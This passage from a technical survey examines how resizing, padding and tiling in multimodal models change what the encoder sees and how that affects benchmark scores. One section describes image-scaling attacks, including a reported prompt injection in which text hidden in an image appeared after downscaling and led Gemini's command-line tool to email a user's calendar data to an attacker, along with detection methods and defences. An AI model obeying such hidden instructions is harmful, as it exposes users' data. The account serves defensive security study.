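No known published study changes only the resizing filter or library and measures a multimodal model's accuracy, on either clean or corrupted images. *VLM-RobustBench* includes resampling among its corruptions, but that tests damage to the source image rather than the choice of software that resizes images before they reach the encoder.

The closest study to a comparison of resizing filters is Vohra and Xu's *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), which tests how ten models respond to padding and bicubic resizing. Human reviewers who checked a sample of the altered images found that padding preserved the content, and that bicubic resizing sometimes added mild blur but rarely changed anything relevant to the task. The models' correct answers were about equally stable on small and large images, but in seven of the ten models, wrong answers were more likely to change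 on small images. Vohra and Xu also cite earlier work in which enlarging or padding an image, without changing its content, lowered the accuracy of open models. These results show that models react to resampling, but not how the effects of different filters compare.

Based on the arithmetic, two antialiased filters should give similar scores on most photographs. Scores from an antialiased filter and one without antialiasing should differ most on large, noisy images, or on images with fine regular detail such as print, fabric or hatching in a chart. A tester could check this easily by shrinking the images to the encoder's exact input size with each filter in turn, so that the model's own software doesn't resize them again.

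### When the small image has different content

An image-scaling attack alters a large image so that it looks normal to a person but turns into a different picture when software shrinks it. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) gives two conditions for success: the shrunken image must be close to the one the attacker wants, and the large image must be indistinguishable from the harmless original.

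The attack works because a resizing filter weights pixels differently from a person. If the filter uses 4 of every 64 pixels, the other 60 determine most of what a person sees but have no effect on the model's input. Xiao and colleagues introduced such attacks in 2019, and Quiring and colleagues analysed their cause in 2020. The attacker needs to know how the software resizes images but nothing about the network. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that attackers can therefore target classifiers they cannot access, and can also hide manipulated images in training data.

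These early attacks mostly targeted classifiers with a fixed input size. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, extended them to multimodal models, which can read text in an image and act on it. The company prepared images containing written instructions that became visible only when the images were shrunk. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the model processes for someone else.

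The company demonstrated the attack on Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and API, on Vertex AI Studio, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, another company's AI assistant. In the command-line test, the user submitted a harmless-looking image, and the model followed the hidden instructions and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The tool did not ask for confirmation because the default configuration for Zapier, a connected service, approved every action automatically.

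The user had little chance of noticing the attack, because the command-line tool showed no preview and Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image rather than the smaller one the model received. Trail of Bits had to identify each service's resizing method before the attack would work, because libraries implement filters of the same name differently.

Trail of Bits' first recommendation is to limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a service does resize or otherwise transform an image, it should show the user the version that the model receives. The company advises against relying on a filter being safe, since attacks are not limited to the common filters. It considers the strongest defence to be a design in which text in an image cannot trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation, which limits the damage even if the attack on the image succeeds.

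Quiring and colleagues proposed two ways to prevent this manipulation, but *Decamouflage* (2020) argues that they can be incompatible with existing scaling software or reduce image quality, and proposes detection instead. One way to detect an attack is to shrink the image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. An ordinary photograph will be blurrier, but a manipulated one will have become a different picture.

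Ordinary images contain no such planned content, so these attacks are not evidence of how often resizing causes mistakes in normal use. But they show that a tester who inspects only the source file may not know what image the model received.

### When different images become identical

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, use the same weakness in reverse by constructing two images that have opposite correct answers to the same question but become numerically identical after preprocessing. In a simple case, an area filter can turn a fine black-and-white checkerboard and a plain grey square into the same grey.

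Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 preprocessing configurations. They constructed pairs of different images that produce identical inputs for 17 of them, and proved that their method could not do so for the other three. Antialiasing does not prevent such pairs. Pillow's box filter produced identical inputs at every ratio for which they could reconstruct its arithmetic. At the whole-number ratios they examined, this filter is the same as the area filter, which Quiring and colleagues had reported to resist image-scaling attacks.

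A model must respond to both images in each pair in the same way, apart from random variation in its output. Its expected accuracy on these pairs is therefore exactly 50%, however good its networks are and however long it reasons. If a fraction κ of the pairs in a test are like this, its accuracy on the whole test cannot exceed 1 − κ/2, which is 90% when κ is 20%. Cakiroglu and colleagues compared a model's scores for the two images in 18 pairs and found no difference in any of them. The scores always differed in 18 control pairs, whose inputs were not identical.

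If the two inputs differ even slightly, some network could in principle tell them apart, so a close resemblance does not prove that the necessary detail is gone. This makes it hard to identify the cause of errors on ordinary images, where people write the correct answers while looking at the full-size file. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite an audit that attributed 86.9% of a strong model's errors in visual mathematics to perception. The audit relied on another model's judgement, which could not establish whether the missing detail had reached the first model.

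They also tested whether software could tell from the preprocessed image alone when a question needed more work, such as further reasoning or a sharper crop. On ordinary benchmark questions, the best choice varied from question to question, but no method they tried did better than always accepting the model's first answer.

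## GPT-4V's tiles and the resizing rules of hosted models

A tester who runs an open model can inspect the pixels that reach its encoder, but a hosted model runs only on its company's servers, so the tester has to rely on the company's documentation and the model's answers. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, is an early example. Its answers to simple counting questions depended on where the objects were in the image, in a pattern that fits the tiles OpenAI described.

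### The 2023 tiling rule

GPT-4V had two detail settings. At low detail, OpenAI charged 85 tokens per image, whatever its size. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Resize parameter for gpt-4-vision-preview*, quotes the company's description of high detail. The software first scaled the image to fit within 2048×2048 pixels, then scaled it again so that its shorter side was 768 pixels. OpenAI charged 170 tokens for every 512-pixel square the image occupied, plus 85 for the image as a whole. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide still listed these steps for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

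The A4 page measures 1448×2048 pixels after the first step and 768×1086 after the second, so r is 0.46. The 10-point type is 13 pixels high and the strokes of an e are 2.8 pixels apart, which is enough to keep them separate. The page occupies two columns and three rows of squares, so it uses 6 × 170 + 85 = 1,105 tokens.

The third row covers only the last 62 pixels of the page's height. The six tiles hold almost twice as many pixels as the page contains, so the software must either fill the rest with blank pixels or let the tiles overlap. OpenAI published the number of tiles but not their positions.

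### Counting errors that depended on position

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-UHD*, tried to work out the positions of GPT-4V's tiles from its mistakes. They made images containing four circles, triangles or squares in red, green or white, moved the shapes from one part of the image to another, and asked GPT-4V how many there were. They asked about each image 15 times because GPT-4V does not always give the same answer.

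GPT-4V gave the correct answer, four, 66.1% of the time. It answered five in 16.6% of cases and three in 10.2%, which are ordinary miscounts. The remaining answers were eight (5.2%) and sixteen (1.9%), two and four times the correct number.

When Xu and colleagues mapped the average answer by position, the map divided into squares 256 pixels wide. The average was highest in the central square, lower in the squares at the middle of each edge, and closest to four in the corners. They inferred that GPT-4V's tiles overlap when an image's size is not a multiple of 512 pixels. The model would then receive some shapes twice or four times and sometimes count every copy.

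The geometry supports the idea that the tiles overlap. OpenAI's rule shrinks any larger square image to 768 pixels on a side, the width of three 256-pixel squares. If the software covers a 768-pixel square with four 512-pixel tiles, one in each corner, the tiles overlap by 256 pixels. All four tiles then cover the centre, two cover the middle of each edge, and only one covers each corner. Tiles laid from the top left without overlap would put the seams 512 pixels from the top and left edges, and the errors would not be symmetrical around the centre.

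But the overlap is still an inference, because OpenAI has not published the layout that would confirm it. Xu and colleagues also measured answers on only one date, 5 March 2024. They point out that training affects how a model answers, which may be why doubling and quadrupling do not dominate the results. Even if the overlap explanation is correct, it accounts for only 7.1 of the 33.9 percentage points of wrong answers, or about a fifth. Five of the nine squares on the map would lie in an overlap, so GPT-4V must usually have recognised the copies as the same shapes.

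In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the content of an image of circles the same and changed only its size, asking 30 times at each size. The answers changed in three stages:

- On images small enough for a single tile, most answers were correct.
- On somewhat larger images, the most common answer was 12, which was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model counted parts of circles cut by the tile edges.
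- On the largest images, the answers were a mixture of 9, 12 and 16. They attribute the 16s to overlapping tiles.

They could not explain many of the smaller changes within these stages. Accuracy also varied among images below 512 pixels, so they suspected that the software pads small images to 512 pixels instead of enlarging them. OpenAI originally did not make clear whether the 768-pixel step enlarges small images. If it did, every version of the picture would have reached the encoder at the same size, and the stages would be hard to explain. OpenAI now states that this step does not enlarge images.

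A person could see the circles clearly at every size. A benchmark that resized such images as a "corruption" would have recorded a large change in GPT-4V's accuracy, and the tiling could have caused much of it.

### How padding misled LLaVA-1.5

Xu and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5, whose preprocessing is public and pads images to a square with grey. They drew blue, green or red rectangles of various shapes, surrounded them with the same grey, and asked for the colour of the area furthest to the left, right, top or bottom. The correct answer was grey, but LLaVA-1.5 gave the rectangle's colour in 87.1% to 100% of cases, depending on the side and the rectangle's shape.

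Xu and colleagues conclude that the model treats grey areas as padding. The encoder can receive identical pixels from a square image with a grey border and a narrower image padded by the software, so the model cannot distinguish them. However, they tested only the padding colour, so the model might also ignore plain borders of other colours.

To measure how much padding hurts performance on ordinary questions, they trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 without it. This version keeps the image's shape and uses at most the original 576 tokens. It scored higher than the original model on all six benchmarks, but only by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

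The difference was larger on some elongated images. Xu and colleagues doubled the longer side of the benchmark images by adding a blank border, which leaves the question and the visible content unchanged. LLaVA-1.5's score on GQA, the test about objects and their relations, fell from 63.3 to 57.9, while the version without padding fell only from 64.1 to 62.5.

Shrinking probably causes most of this. For a square photograph, the extra border halves r in LLaVA-1.5 but lowers it by only about 30% in the version without padding. But both versions lost more than 5 points on VQAv2, so keeping more pixels did not help on every test.

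### The rules in late 2026

**OpenAI** now divides images into 32-pixel patches for its newer models, although GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 still use tiles. According to OpenAI's guide of October 2026, its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, has three size settings. The default, "original", keeps the image as it is unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. "High" shrinks it to at most 2,500 patches, and "low" shrinks it to fit within 512×512 pixels.

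OpenAI rejects an image if it still needs more than 30,000 patches after these steps. An A4 page scanned at 600 dots per inch would need 34,320, so a user would have to shrink it first or choose "high". OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives a similar example for GPT-5.6, in which the service rejects a 6000×6000-pixel image at "original" but shrinks and accepts it at "high".

OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends "original" for handwriting, dense tables and low-contrast scans. It notes that small fields on a form, such as email addresses and phone numbers, tend to degrade first when the image shrinks.

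**Anthropic** divides images into 28-pixel patches and counts each patch as one visual token. Anthropic's *Vision* guide of November 2026 limits images to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, and to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for older models. The software shrinks an image until it meets both limits, then pads the right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28 pixels. The service rejects images with a side longer than 8,000 pixels.

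The token limit often matters more than the pixel limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1075×1520 pixels. Both sides are below the 1,568-pixel limit, but the page would need 2,145 tokens, so the older models receive it at 924×1307. They receive the 200-dot scan at the same size. A finer scan therefore doesn't make the letters any larger for these models, and getting more detail without cropping requires a model with the newer limits.

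The older limits have changed little since April 2024, when Anthropic gave them as 1,568 pixels and about 1,600 tokens. Anthropic told users that larger images would slow the response without improving performance. This was true because the service discarded the extra pixels, so it does not show that the model could not have used them.

According to **Google**'s *Media resolution* guide of October 2026, Gemini 3 and 4 use up to about 1,120 tokens per image by default, and users can choose 280, 560 or 2,240 instead. The guide gives no pixel sizes or maximum dimensions for these settings, so a tester cannot calculate the height of the letters in pixels. Gemma 4 receives the A4 page's type at 22 pixels with a budget of 1,120 tokens, but the guide gives no evidence that Gemini's tokens cover the same area.

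Google's earlier rules were different. By default, Gemini 2.5 used 256 tokens per image and added more through a step that Google calls "Pan & Scan", for a total of about 2,048. Gemini 2.0 cut larger images into 768-pixel tiles of 258 tokens each. In the forum thread *Strange image token counting with gemini-2.0-flash*, a user quotes this rule and reports token counts that did not match it.

For the 200-dot A4 page, the published rules give these results:

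| Model and setting | Page after resizing (pixels) | 10-point type (pixels) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, high (2023) | 768×1086 | 13 | 1,105 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 362×512 | 6 | 231 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | about 1335×1888 | 22 | 2,974 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original (default) | 1654×2339 | 28 | 4,618 |
| Claude before 4.7 | 924×1307 | 16 | 1,551 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1624×2296 | 27 | 4,756 |
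| Gemini 3 and 4, default | not published | unknown | up to about 1,120 |

The token counts are not comparable between companies. OpenAI, for example, multiplies the number of patches by 1.2 for billing, so Astra's 4,618 tokens correspond to 3,848 patches. But the letter heights show how much the default treatment of a page has improved, since GPT-4V received each letter at less than half its original height and GPT-6 Astra receives it at full height.

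### Where the patch boundaries fall

Two versions of an image with almost the same number of pixels can differ in where the patch boundaries cross its content. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports periodic drops in the accuracy of hosted models when regular structure in an image lines up with the patch grid.

*Grid2Matrix* (2026) examined patch alignment in open encoders, where the patch size is known. It kept the image at 512×512 pixels and the patches at 16×16, and varied the number of coloured cells in a grid. It then used small classifiers to recover the cells from the features of the unchanged encoders. Accuracy generally fell as the grids became denser, but it could differ considerably between grids of nearly the same density. The classifiers recovered a cell more accurately when it lay mostly within one patch than when patch boundaries cut through it.

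Alignment helped here. A 32×32 grid puts one cell in each patch, while a 48×48 grid puts one and a half cells along each side of a patch, so patch boundaries cut through many cells. Whether alignment helps or harms may therefore depend on whether the question is about a cell's colour, which lies inside it, or its outline, which lies at its edge.

This should matter little for most photographs, because their edges fall at irregular distances. Tables, crossword grids and charts with evenly spaced lines are more likely to be affected. Resizing such images by a few per cent changes the alignment even if it removes almost no detail, so a difference in accuracy between two sizes does not always mean that one was too small.

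### What a hosted model's score measures

The same setting can mean different sizes at different times. In June 2026, OpenAI described "low" as a 512×512-pixel version of the image. By October, its guide limited "low" on GPT-5.4 to 2,048 pixels per side and 6,144 patches. The type on the A4 page would be about 6 pixels high under the June description and 24 under the October one, more than the 22 pixels at "high". For GPT-5.2 at "high", the two versions of the guide give 17 and 24 pixels.

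OpenAI may have changed the service, or it may have corrected the guide. A test by OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, suggests that the service did change, at least for "low" on GPT-5.4-mini. In OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, this model scored 46.1% at "low" and 55.8% at the default setting, and "low" cost little more than half as much per question. Under the October rules, "low" never leaves fewer pixels than the default, so it should be neither cheaper nor less accurate.

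The same test shows how much a setting can affect a comparison between models. OpenRouter asked five models the 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro Vision, a version of the college-level test that puts the question itself into the image:

| Model | Low detail | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5% | 78.4% |
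| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro at the default setting but 10 points lower at low detail. However, "low" meant a 512-pixel image for GPT-5.5 and a budget of 280 tokens for Gemini, so the result does not show that GPT-5.5 handles small images worse. OpenRouter ran each test only once, so the small difference at the default setting may be due to chance. Losses of 10 points or more within one model are too large to be due to chance, and they came from a setting that many evaluations do not report.

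GPT-5.5 partly compensated by using more reasoning tokens, 1,180 per question at low detail compared with 730 at the default. The smaller image therefore cost more, at 5.1 cents per question instead of 4.5.

The improvement in default settings also complicates robustness tests. If the resizing filter averages all the source pixels, noise of 0.10 on the A4 page falls to about 0.046 before it reaches GPT-4o, which uses the same tiling rule as GPT-4V. GPT-6 Astra receives the full 0.10. A benchmark could therefore show a larger loss for Astra on noisy pages, even if Astra's encoder handles noise better. None of the three companies names its resizing filter in its guide, so the figure for GPT-4o is an estimate.

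A hosted model's score therefore reflects both the model and its preprocessing on the date of the test. A tester can limit the uncertainty by shrinking the images before sending them. Every OpenAI and Anthropic setting in the table except Astra's "low" accepts an A4 page at 768×1086 pixels without further resizing. If the tester adds the noise after shrinking the images, all these models receive it at the same strength, but the test no longer measures how they would handle the original scan.

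Anthropic also lets users request an error instead of an automatic resize, which guarantees that any accepted image has kept its dimensions. The option does not cover PDF files, because Anthropic's servers convert PDF pages into images at a size the user cannot control. The same page can therefore reach Claude at different sizes, depending on whether the tester sends it as a PNG or a PDF.

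## Dynamic tiling in InternVL and NVIDIA's test of removing it

Outsiders had to infer where GPT-4V's tiles fell, but the tiling code for InternVL, a family of open models from the Chinese research group OpenGVLab, is public, so we can calculate the size at which an image reaches the encoder. The code resizes images unevenly. It enlarges some small photographs fivefold, and one extra pixel can double an image's resolution. In November 2025, NVIDIA published a test in which it retrained one of its own models without tiles, which helps separate the effect of resizing an image from the effect of cutting it up.

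### How the software chooses a grid

In *How do I use dynamic resolution?*, the user nofreewill asked OpenGVLab why InternVL's encoder returned a single 448×448 centre crop when it was described as using 1 to 12 tiles. The standard image processor on Hugging Face did not include the tiling step, and OpenGVLab replied with the missing code. Anyone who tests the model without this code is unknowingly testing it at a fixed resolution.

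The code works as follows:

1. List every grid of columns and rows that has no more tiles than the maximum, starting with the smallest. With a maximum of 12 there are 35 grids.
2. Divide the image's width by its height, do the same for each grid, and choose the grid with the smallest difference.
3. If two grids are equally close, as 1×1 and 2×2 always are, take the larger one only if the image has more than half as many pixels as that grid.
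4. Resize the image to fill the grid exactly, stretching it if the shapes differ.
5. Cut it into square tiles.
6. If there is more than one tile, add a thumbnail by squeezing the whole original image into a square of the same size as a tile.

The image's size matters only in the third step. The 35 grids have 29 different shapes, and only five of these (1:1, 2:1, 1:2, 3:1 and 1:3) come in more than one size. For every other shape, a tiny image gets as many tiles as a huge one.

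The public code of Mini-Monkey, a model built on InternVL, contains the same function for choosing a grid, in *internvl chat*. The code OpenGVLab posted allows at most 6 tiles by default, so a tester who copies it unchanged may give the model fewer pixels than its developers did.

InternVL3 uses 448-pixel tiles, as version 1.5 did (InternVL, 2025), and InternVL3.5 keeps the same strategy (OpenGVLab, *InternVL3_5-8B*). A "Flash" version of InternVL3.5 adds a small network that gives each tile either 256 or 64 tokens, depending on how much content it detects, so a blurred tile could get fewer tokens than a sharp one. OpenGVLab also applied random JPEG compression to training images, which may make these models less sensitive to JPEG corruption regardless of how the images are tiled.

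### Small changes that double the number of tiles

NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano V2 VL, an open model with 12 billion parameters, chooses its grids in the same way but uses 512-pixel tiles. Each tile yields 1,024 vectors, which the model merges into 256 tokens. The maximum during training was 12 tiles plus a thumbnail. The following examples put these settings into InternVL's code:

| Image (pixels) | Grid (columns × rows) | Size after resizing | r (height) | Tokens |
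|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4 page, 1654×2339 | 2×3 | 1024×1536 | 0.66 | 1,792 |
| The same page on its side, 2339×1654 | 4×3 | 2048×1536 | 0.93 | 3,328 |
| US Letter page, 1700×2200 | 3×4 | 1536×2048 | 0.93 | 3,328 |
| Photograph, 400×300 | 4×3 | 2048×1536 | 5.12 | 3,328 |
| Square, 724×724 | 1×1 | 512×512 | 0.71 | 256 |
| Square, 725×725 | 2×2 | 1024×1024 | 1.41 | 1,280 |

The A4 page has a width-to-height ratio of 0.707, compared with 0.667 for the 2×3 grid and 0.750 for the 3×4 grid. Dynamic tiling selects the 2×3 grid because its ratio is slightly closer, differing by 0.040 rather than 0.043. The page is proportionally wider than this grid, so resizing shrinks its width more than its height and makes the letters about 6% taller relative to their width. The 10-point type is then 18 pixels high, and the strokes of an e are 3.9 pixels apart, far enough to be clearly separate.

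If the scan were three pixels wider (0.4 mm of paper), it would get the 3×4 grid, with twice as many tiles and type 24 pixels high. US Letter paper is wide enough to get that grid, so the same 10-point type reaches the encoder at 26 pixels high on a Letter page and 18 on an A4 page.

Turning the A4 page on its side also doubles the number of tiles. The code compares plain differences between ratios, and these differences change when width and height are swapped. The sideways page has a ratio of 1.414, which is slightly closer to 4/3 than to 3/2. In a test that used rotation as a corruption, the encoder would receive twice as many pixels for the rotated page as for the upright one, which could hide some of the harm from rotation.

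The 400×300 photograph has exactly the same aspect ratio as the 4×3 grid, and the list has no smaller grid of that shape. The software therefore enlarges the photograph to 2048×1536, which multiplies the pixel count by 26 but adds no information. A 400×400 photograph has more original pixels but gets one tile and 256 tokens.

For square images, the third step determines the grid. A 2×2 grid has 1024×1024 pixels, so the threshold is half of that, or 524,288 pixels. A 724-pixel square has 524,176 pixels and falls just short, while a 725-pixel square has 525,625 and passes. That one extra pixel per side raises r from 0.71 to 1.41. The next increase, to nine tiles, occurs at 1,087 pixels per side.

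A blur 3 source pixels wide is therefore 2.1 encoder pixels wide in the 724-pixel image and 4.2 in the 725-pixel one. In the 400×300 photograph it is 15 encoder pixels wide, about the width of a patch. The objects are enlarged along with the blur, so the encoder must recognise them at very different scales. A benchmark with images of mixed sizes and shapes will contain many of these jumps in scale, and its severity levels don't account for them.

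### Rules that keep an image's shape

Other tiling rules avoid some of these effects. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *TokenPacker*, keep the image's proportions and fill the rest of the grid with blank pixels. Their software picks the grid with the highest score:

score = F + 0.1·S

F is the share of the grid that the image fills after resizing. S is the area the original image and the grid share when one lies on top of the other, divided by the total area they cover. Through S, the image's size has a small effect on the score, whatever the image's shape. With 336-pixel tiles and a maximum of 16, the 400×300 photograph scores 1.01 on a 4×3 grid and 0.83 on a single tile. Padding prevents the photograph from being stretched, but it is still enlarged by a factor of 3.4.

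Molmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, does limit enlargement. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software chooses the grid that needs the least enlargement and, in a tie, the smallest grid. For the 400×300 photograph, it chooses a grid two tiles wide and one high, which enlarges the image by only 12%. The software fills the rest of the grid with black padding. It also marks each patch as containing no padding, some padding or only padding, so that the model can distinguish padding from black edges in the photograph itself. LLaVA-1.5 has no such marker, which may be why it mistook plain grey areas for padding.

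### What happened when NVIDIA removed the tiles

Comparisons between tiled and untiled models usually involve different encoders and training data as well. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* describes a more controlled test, in which NVIDIA trained three versions of its model on the same data, with about 26 million multimodal samples in the main stage. The first version used tiles. The second encoded the whole image at native resolution. The third also encoded the image whole, but after resizing it to the dimensions that the tiling rule would have chosen.

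OCRBench tests how well models read text in many kinds of images. Its successor, OCRBench-V2, has English and Chinese parts. Most of the other tests contain questions about diagrams, charts, documents and infographics.

| Benchmark | Tiles | Native resolution | Native, at the tiled size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (diagrams) | 87.1 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| ChartQA | 89.8 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| DocVQA | 94.5 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
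| InfographicVQA | 80.2 | 80.7 | 79.0 |
| MMMU | 56.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| MathVista | 69.7 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| OCRBench | 84.5 | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| OCRBench-V2, English | 61.4 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| OCRBench-V2, Chinese | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.7 |
| TextVQA | 85.6 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| **Average** | **75.0** | **74.8** | **75.1** |

On OCRBench, the native version scored 1.7 points below the tiled one. NVIDIA added the third version to test whether this was because the tiling rule enlarges small images. The two native versions differ only in the size and proportions of the image, so comparing them isolates the effect of resizing. Resizing raised the score by 2.5 points, to slightly above the tiled version's. The tiled version's advantage on this test therefore seems to have come from enlarging images, with no benefit from cutting them into tiles.

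Enlarging an image adds no detail, but it spreads the existing detail over more tokens. At the native size of 400×300, each token covers 32×32 pixels, enough for several small letters. At 2048×1536, each token covers about 6×6 of the original pixels, so a single letter extends over several tokens. The model made better use of the same information at the larger size. Some errors on small images are therefore due to the network's patch size and training, even though preprocessing can correct them.

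The same resize shrinks large pages, and on the A4 scan it removes 59% of the pixels that the native version could use. This might explain why the resize lowered the InfographicVQA score by 1.7 points while scores on ChartQA, AI2D and TextVQA rose. Scores broken down by image size would show whether this explanation is right.

On the English part of OCRBench-V2, the tiled version scored 61.4 and both native versions scored 57.6, a difference that size does not explain. NVIDIA had no explanation and planned to investigate further. Unlike the native versions, the tiled version also received a thumbnail. It merged neighbouring vectors with pixel shuffle, which joins them end to end, while the native versions used a convolution, which combines them with learned weights. Either difference could have affected the scores, and so could the cutting itself, although one would normally expect cuts to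 make reading harder.

Whatever the cause, it does not apply to Chinese text. There the plain native version did best, the resized version scored 2.6 points lower, and the tiled version scored another 2.2 points below that. A tester who looked only at the English part would therefore conclude that tiling helps reading, when it lowers the score on the Chinese part.

The way NVIDIA chose its scores also makes small differences hard to interpret. It tested the last ten checkpoints of each version (copies of the model saved during training) and reported the one with the highest average, so the reported scores are partly due to luck. If the averages varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of ten would typically be 0.3 points above the mean, which is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest averages in the table. The procedure should not favour any of the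 three versions much, since each had ten checkpoints, but differences this small are no reason to rank them.

The larger differences on single tests are harder to attribute to chance. NVIDIA selected checkpoints by their average score, so luck on any one test had less influence on the choice. The 2.5-point difference on OCRBench corresponds to 25 of 1,000 questions. Still, NVIDIA reports one training run per version, and a second run might have shifted individual scores by a point or more.

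### Words cut at the borders

The 2×3 grid cuts the A4 page vertically down the middle, through every full-width line of print. In most lines, the cut falls inside a word. The encoder processes the two tiles separately, so the language model has to join the halves of the word. If it receives the tiles one after another, with 16 tokens per row and 256 per tile, the two halves are 241 tokens apart.

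*Mini-Monkey* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting errors the "semantic sawtooth effect". In one example, tiling cut through the words "classrooms" and "school". The 2-billion-parameter InternVL2 model answered with text from elsewhere in the image, while the 26-billion-parameter version answered correctly. A larger language model may be better at joining the pieces, but this is only one image.

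Their remedy is to give the model the image twice, cut in different places. One copy has a fine grid of up to 24 tiles, and the other a coarser grid of 3 to 8. For example, a grid three tiles wide is cut at one third and two thirds of the width, while a grid two tiles wide is cut at one half. A word that the first grid splits is then likely to be whole in the second. The model also receives a thumbnail.

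| InternVL2-2B with | TextVQA | OCRBench (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual tiles | 73.4 | 784 |
| Its usual tiles, further training | 73.3 | 787 |
| 48 tiles | 74.0 | 767 |
| Overlapping tiles | 70.6 | 758 |
| A second grid, no further training | 75.2 | 800 |
| A second grid, further training | 76.0 | 806 |

The second grid improved both scores even without further training, and neither training alone nor more tiles had the same effect, so cuts at tile borders are a plausible cause of roughly 2 points of errors on these tests. But the second grid also shows the model the whole image at another scale, which might help even where no word was cut. An earlier method that uses several scales raised TextVQA to 74.8 but lowered OCRBench to 776, so scale alone probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

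The second grid added 1.8 points on TextVQA for the 1-billion-parameter version, 2.6 for the 2-billion version and 1.9 for the 8-billion version. These gains don't clearly support Huang and colleagues' view that the problem is most evident in small models.

They also attribute the small gain on ChartQA, 0.3 points, to the low resolution of its images, which would make cutting less of a problem. This is doubtful, because InternVL's rule usually cuts a small chart as many times as a large one of the same shape. Charts contain little running text, so perhaps fewer cuts go through words. But the gain was also small, 0.5 points, on DocVQA, whose scanned documents have plenty of text.

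### Why overlap helped one model and harmed another

Overlapping neighbouring tiles can avoid splitting a word, but in Huang and colleagues' test it made InternVL2-2B score 2.8 points lower on TextVQA and answer 26 fewer OCRBench questions correctly. They suspect that the duplicated content leads the model to describe things that are not there. If GPT-4V's tiles also overlap, its overcounting of shapes would be an example of the same problem.

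Molmo's tiles also overlap, with a margin of four patches, or 56 pixels. The encoder uses the margin as context for the patches beside it, and the software then discards the margin's vectors, so the language model receives vectors that cover the image exactly once. It receives them row by row across the whole image, with a marker at the end of each row, so the two halves of a word split between tiles stay next to each other.

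Deitke and colleagues trained versions of the model with and without overlap between tiles. The average over eleven benchmarks was 76.9 with overlap and 75.7 without it, even though overlap slightly reduces the number of pixels available for the image. A version that received only the whole image at 336×336 pixels averaged 62.8. Using several tiles instead of one small image therefore added 12.9 points, and overlap added another 1.2. Most of the benefit of tiling comes from the extra pixels, and cutting the image at tile borders removes only a small part of it.

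Training may also explain some of the contrast with InternVL2-2B, which was trained on tiles without overlap. Molmo was sensitive to changes in tiling between training and testing. Using more tiles at test time than in training generally improved its scores but could make counting and captioning worse, so Deitke and colleagues kept the number of tiles the same as in training for those tasks.

### What the thumbnail restores

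The thumbnail is the only view that shows the whole image uncut. It gives the model an overview, but it is too small to help the model read a word in ordinary print that is split between tiles.

In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning*, Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish (2025) measured how much this overview matters. They reproduced the method of Monkey, a 2023 model that splits images into tiles, with a different encoder and language model, and trained five versions. One received the whole image as a single input, and the other four received 2×2 or 3×3 tiles, with or without a thumbnail. In POPE, one of their tests, the model must say whether particular objects are in a photograph.

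| Input | TextVQA | GQA | ScienceQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image only | 52.99 | 54.08 | 71.34 | 78.57 |
| 2×2 tiles | 39.83 | 50.80 | 73.53 | 81.86 |
| 2×2 tiles and thumbnail | 49.96 | 54.20 | 78.19 | 81.53 |
| 3×3 tiles | 36.25 | 38.54 | 66.09 | 33.01 |
| 3×3 tiles and thumbnail | 49.63 | 53.82 | 80.17 | 77.00 |

Without a thumbnail, 3×3 tiles lowered the GQA score by more than 15 points, and adding the thumbnail recovered nearly all of those points. Cutting an image into tiles can separate the objects whose relations GQA tests. The POPE score of 33 is so low that something besides the cuts may have gone wrong. A model that answered "yes" to every question would score about 67, so this version must have answered "no" far too often.

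On TextVQA, all four tiled versions scored below the one that received only the whole image, by 13 and 17 points without a thumbnail and by about 3 points with one. This is puzzling because tiles should make letters larger and easier to read. Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues list small text among the things that tiling helped with, but these scores indicate the opposite. They suggest that simply joining the tokens of all the tiles in one sequence may not be good enough for text scattered across an image.

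Molmo and TokenPacker both mark the end of each row for the language model, and TokenPacker also puts a comma between tiles. Molmo's developers also trained the whole model on far more detailed descriptions, whereas Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues adapted the language model only through small add-on layers. Their model's loss on TextVQA may therefore reflect how well it learned to assemble tiles, and a better-trained model could gain from the same tiling.

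## Native resolution in the Qwen models

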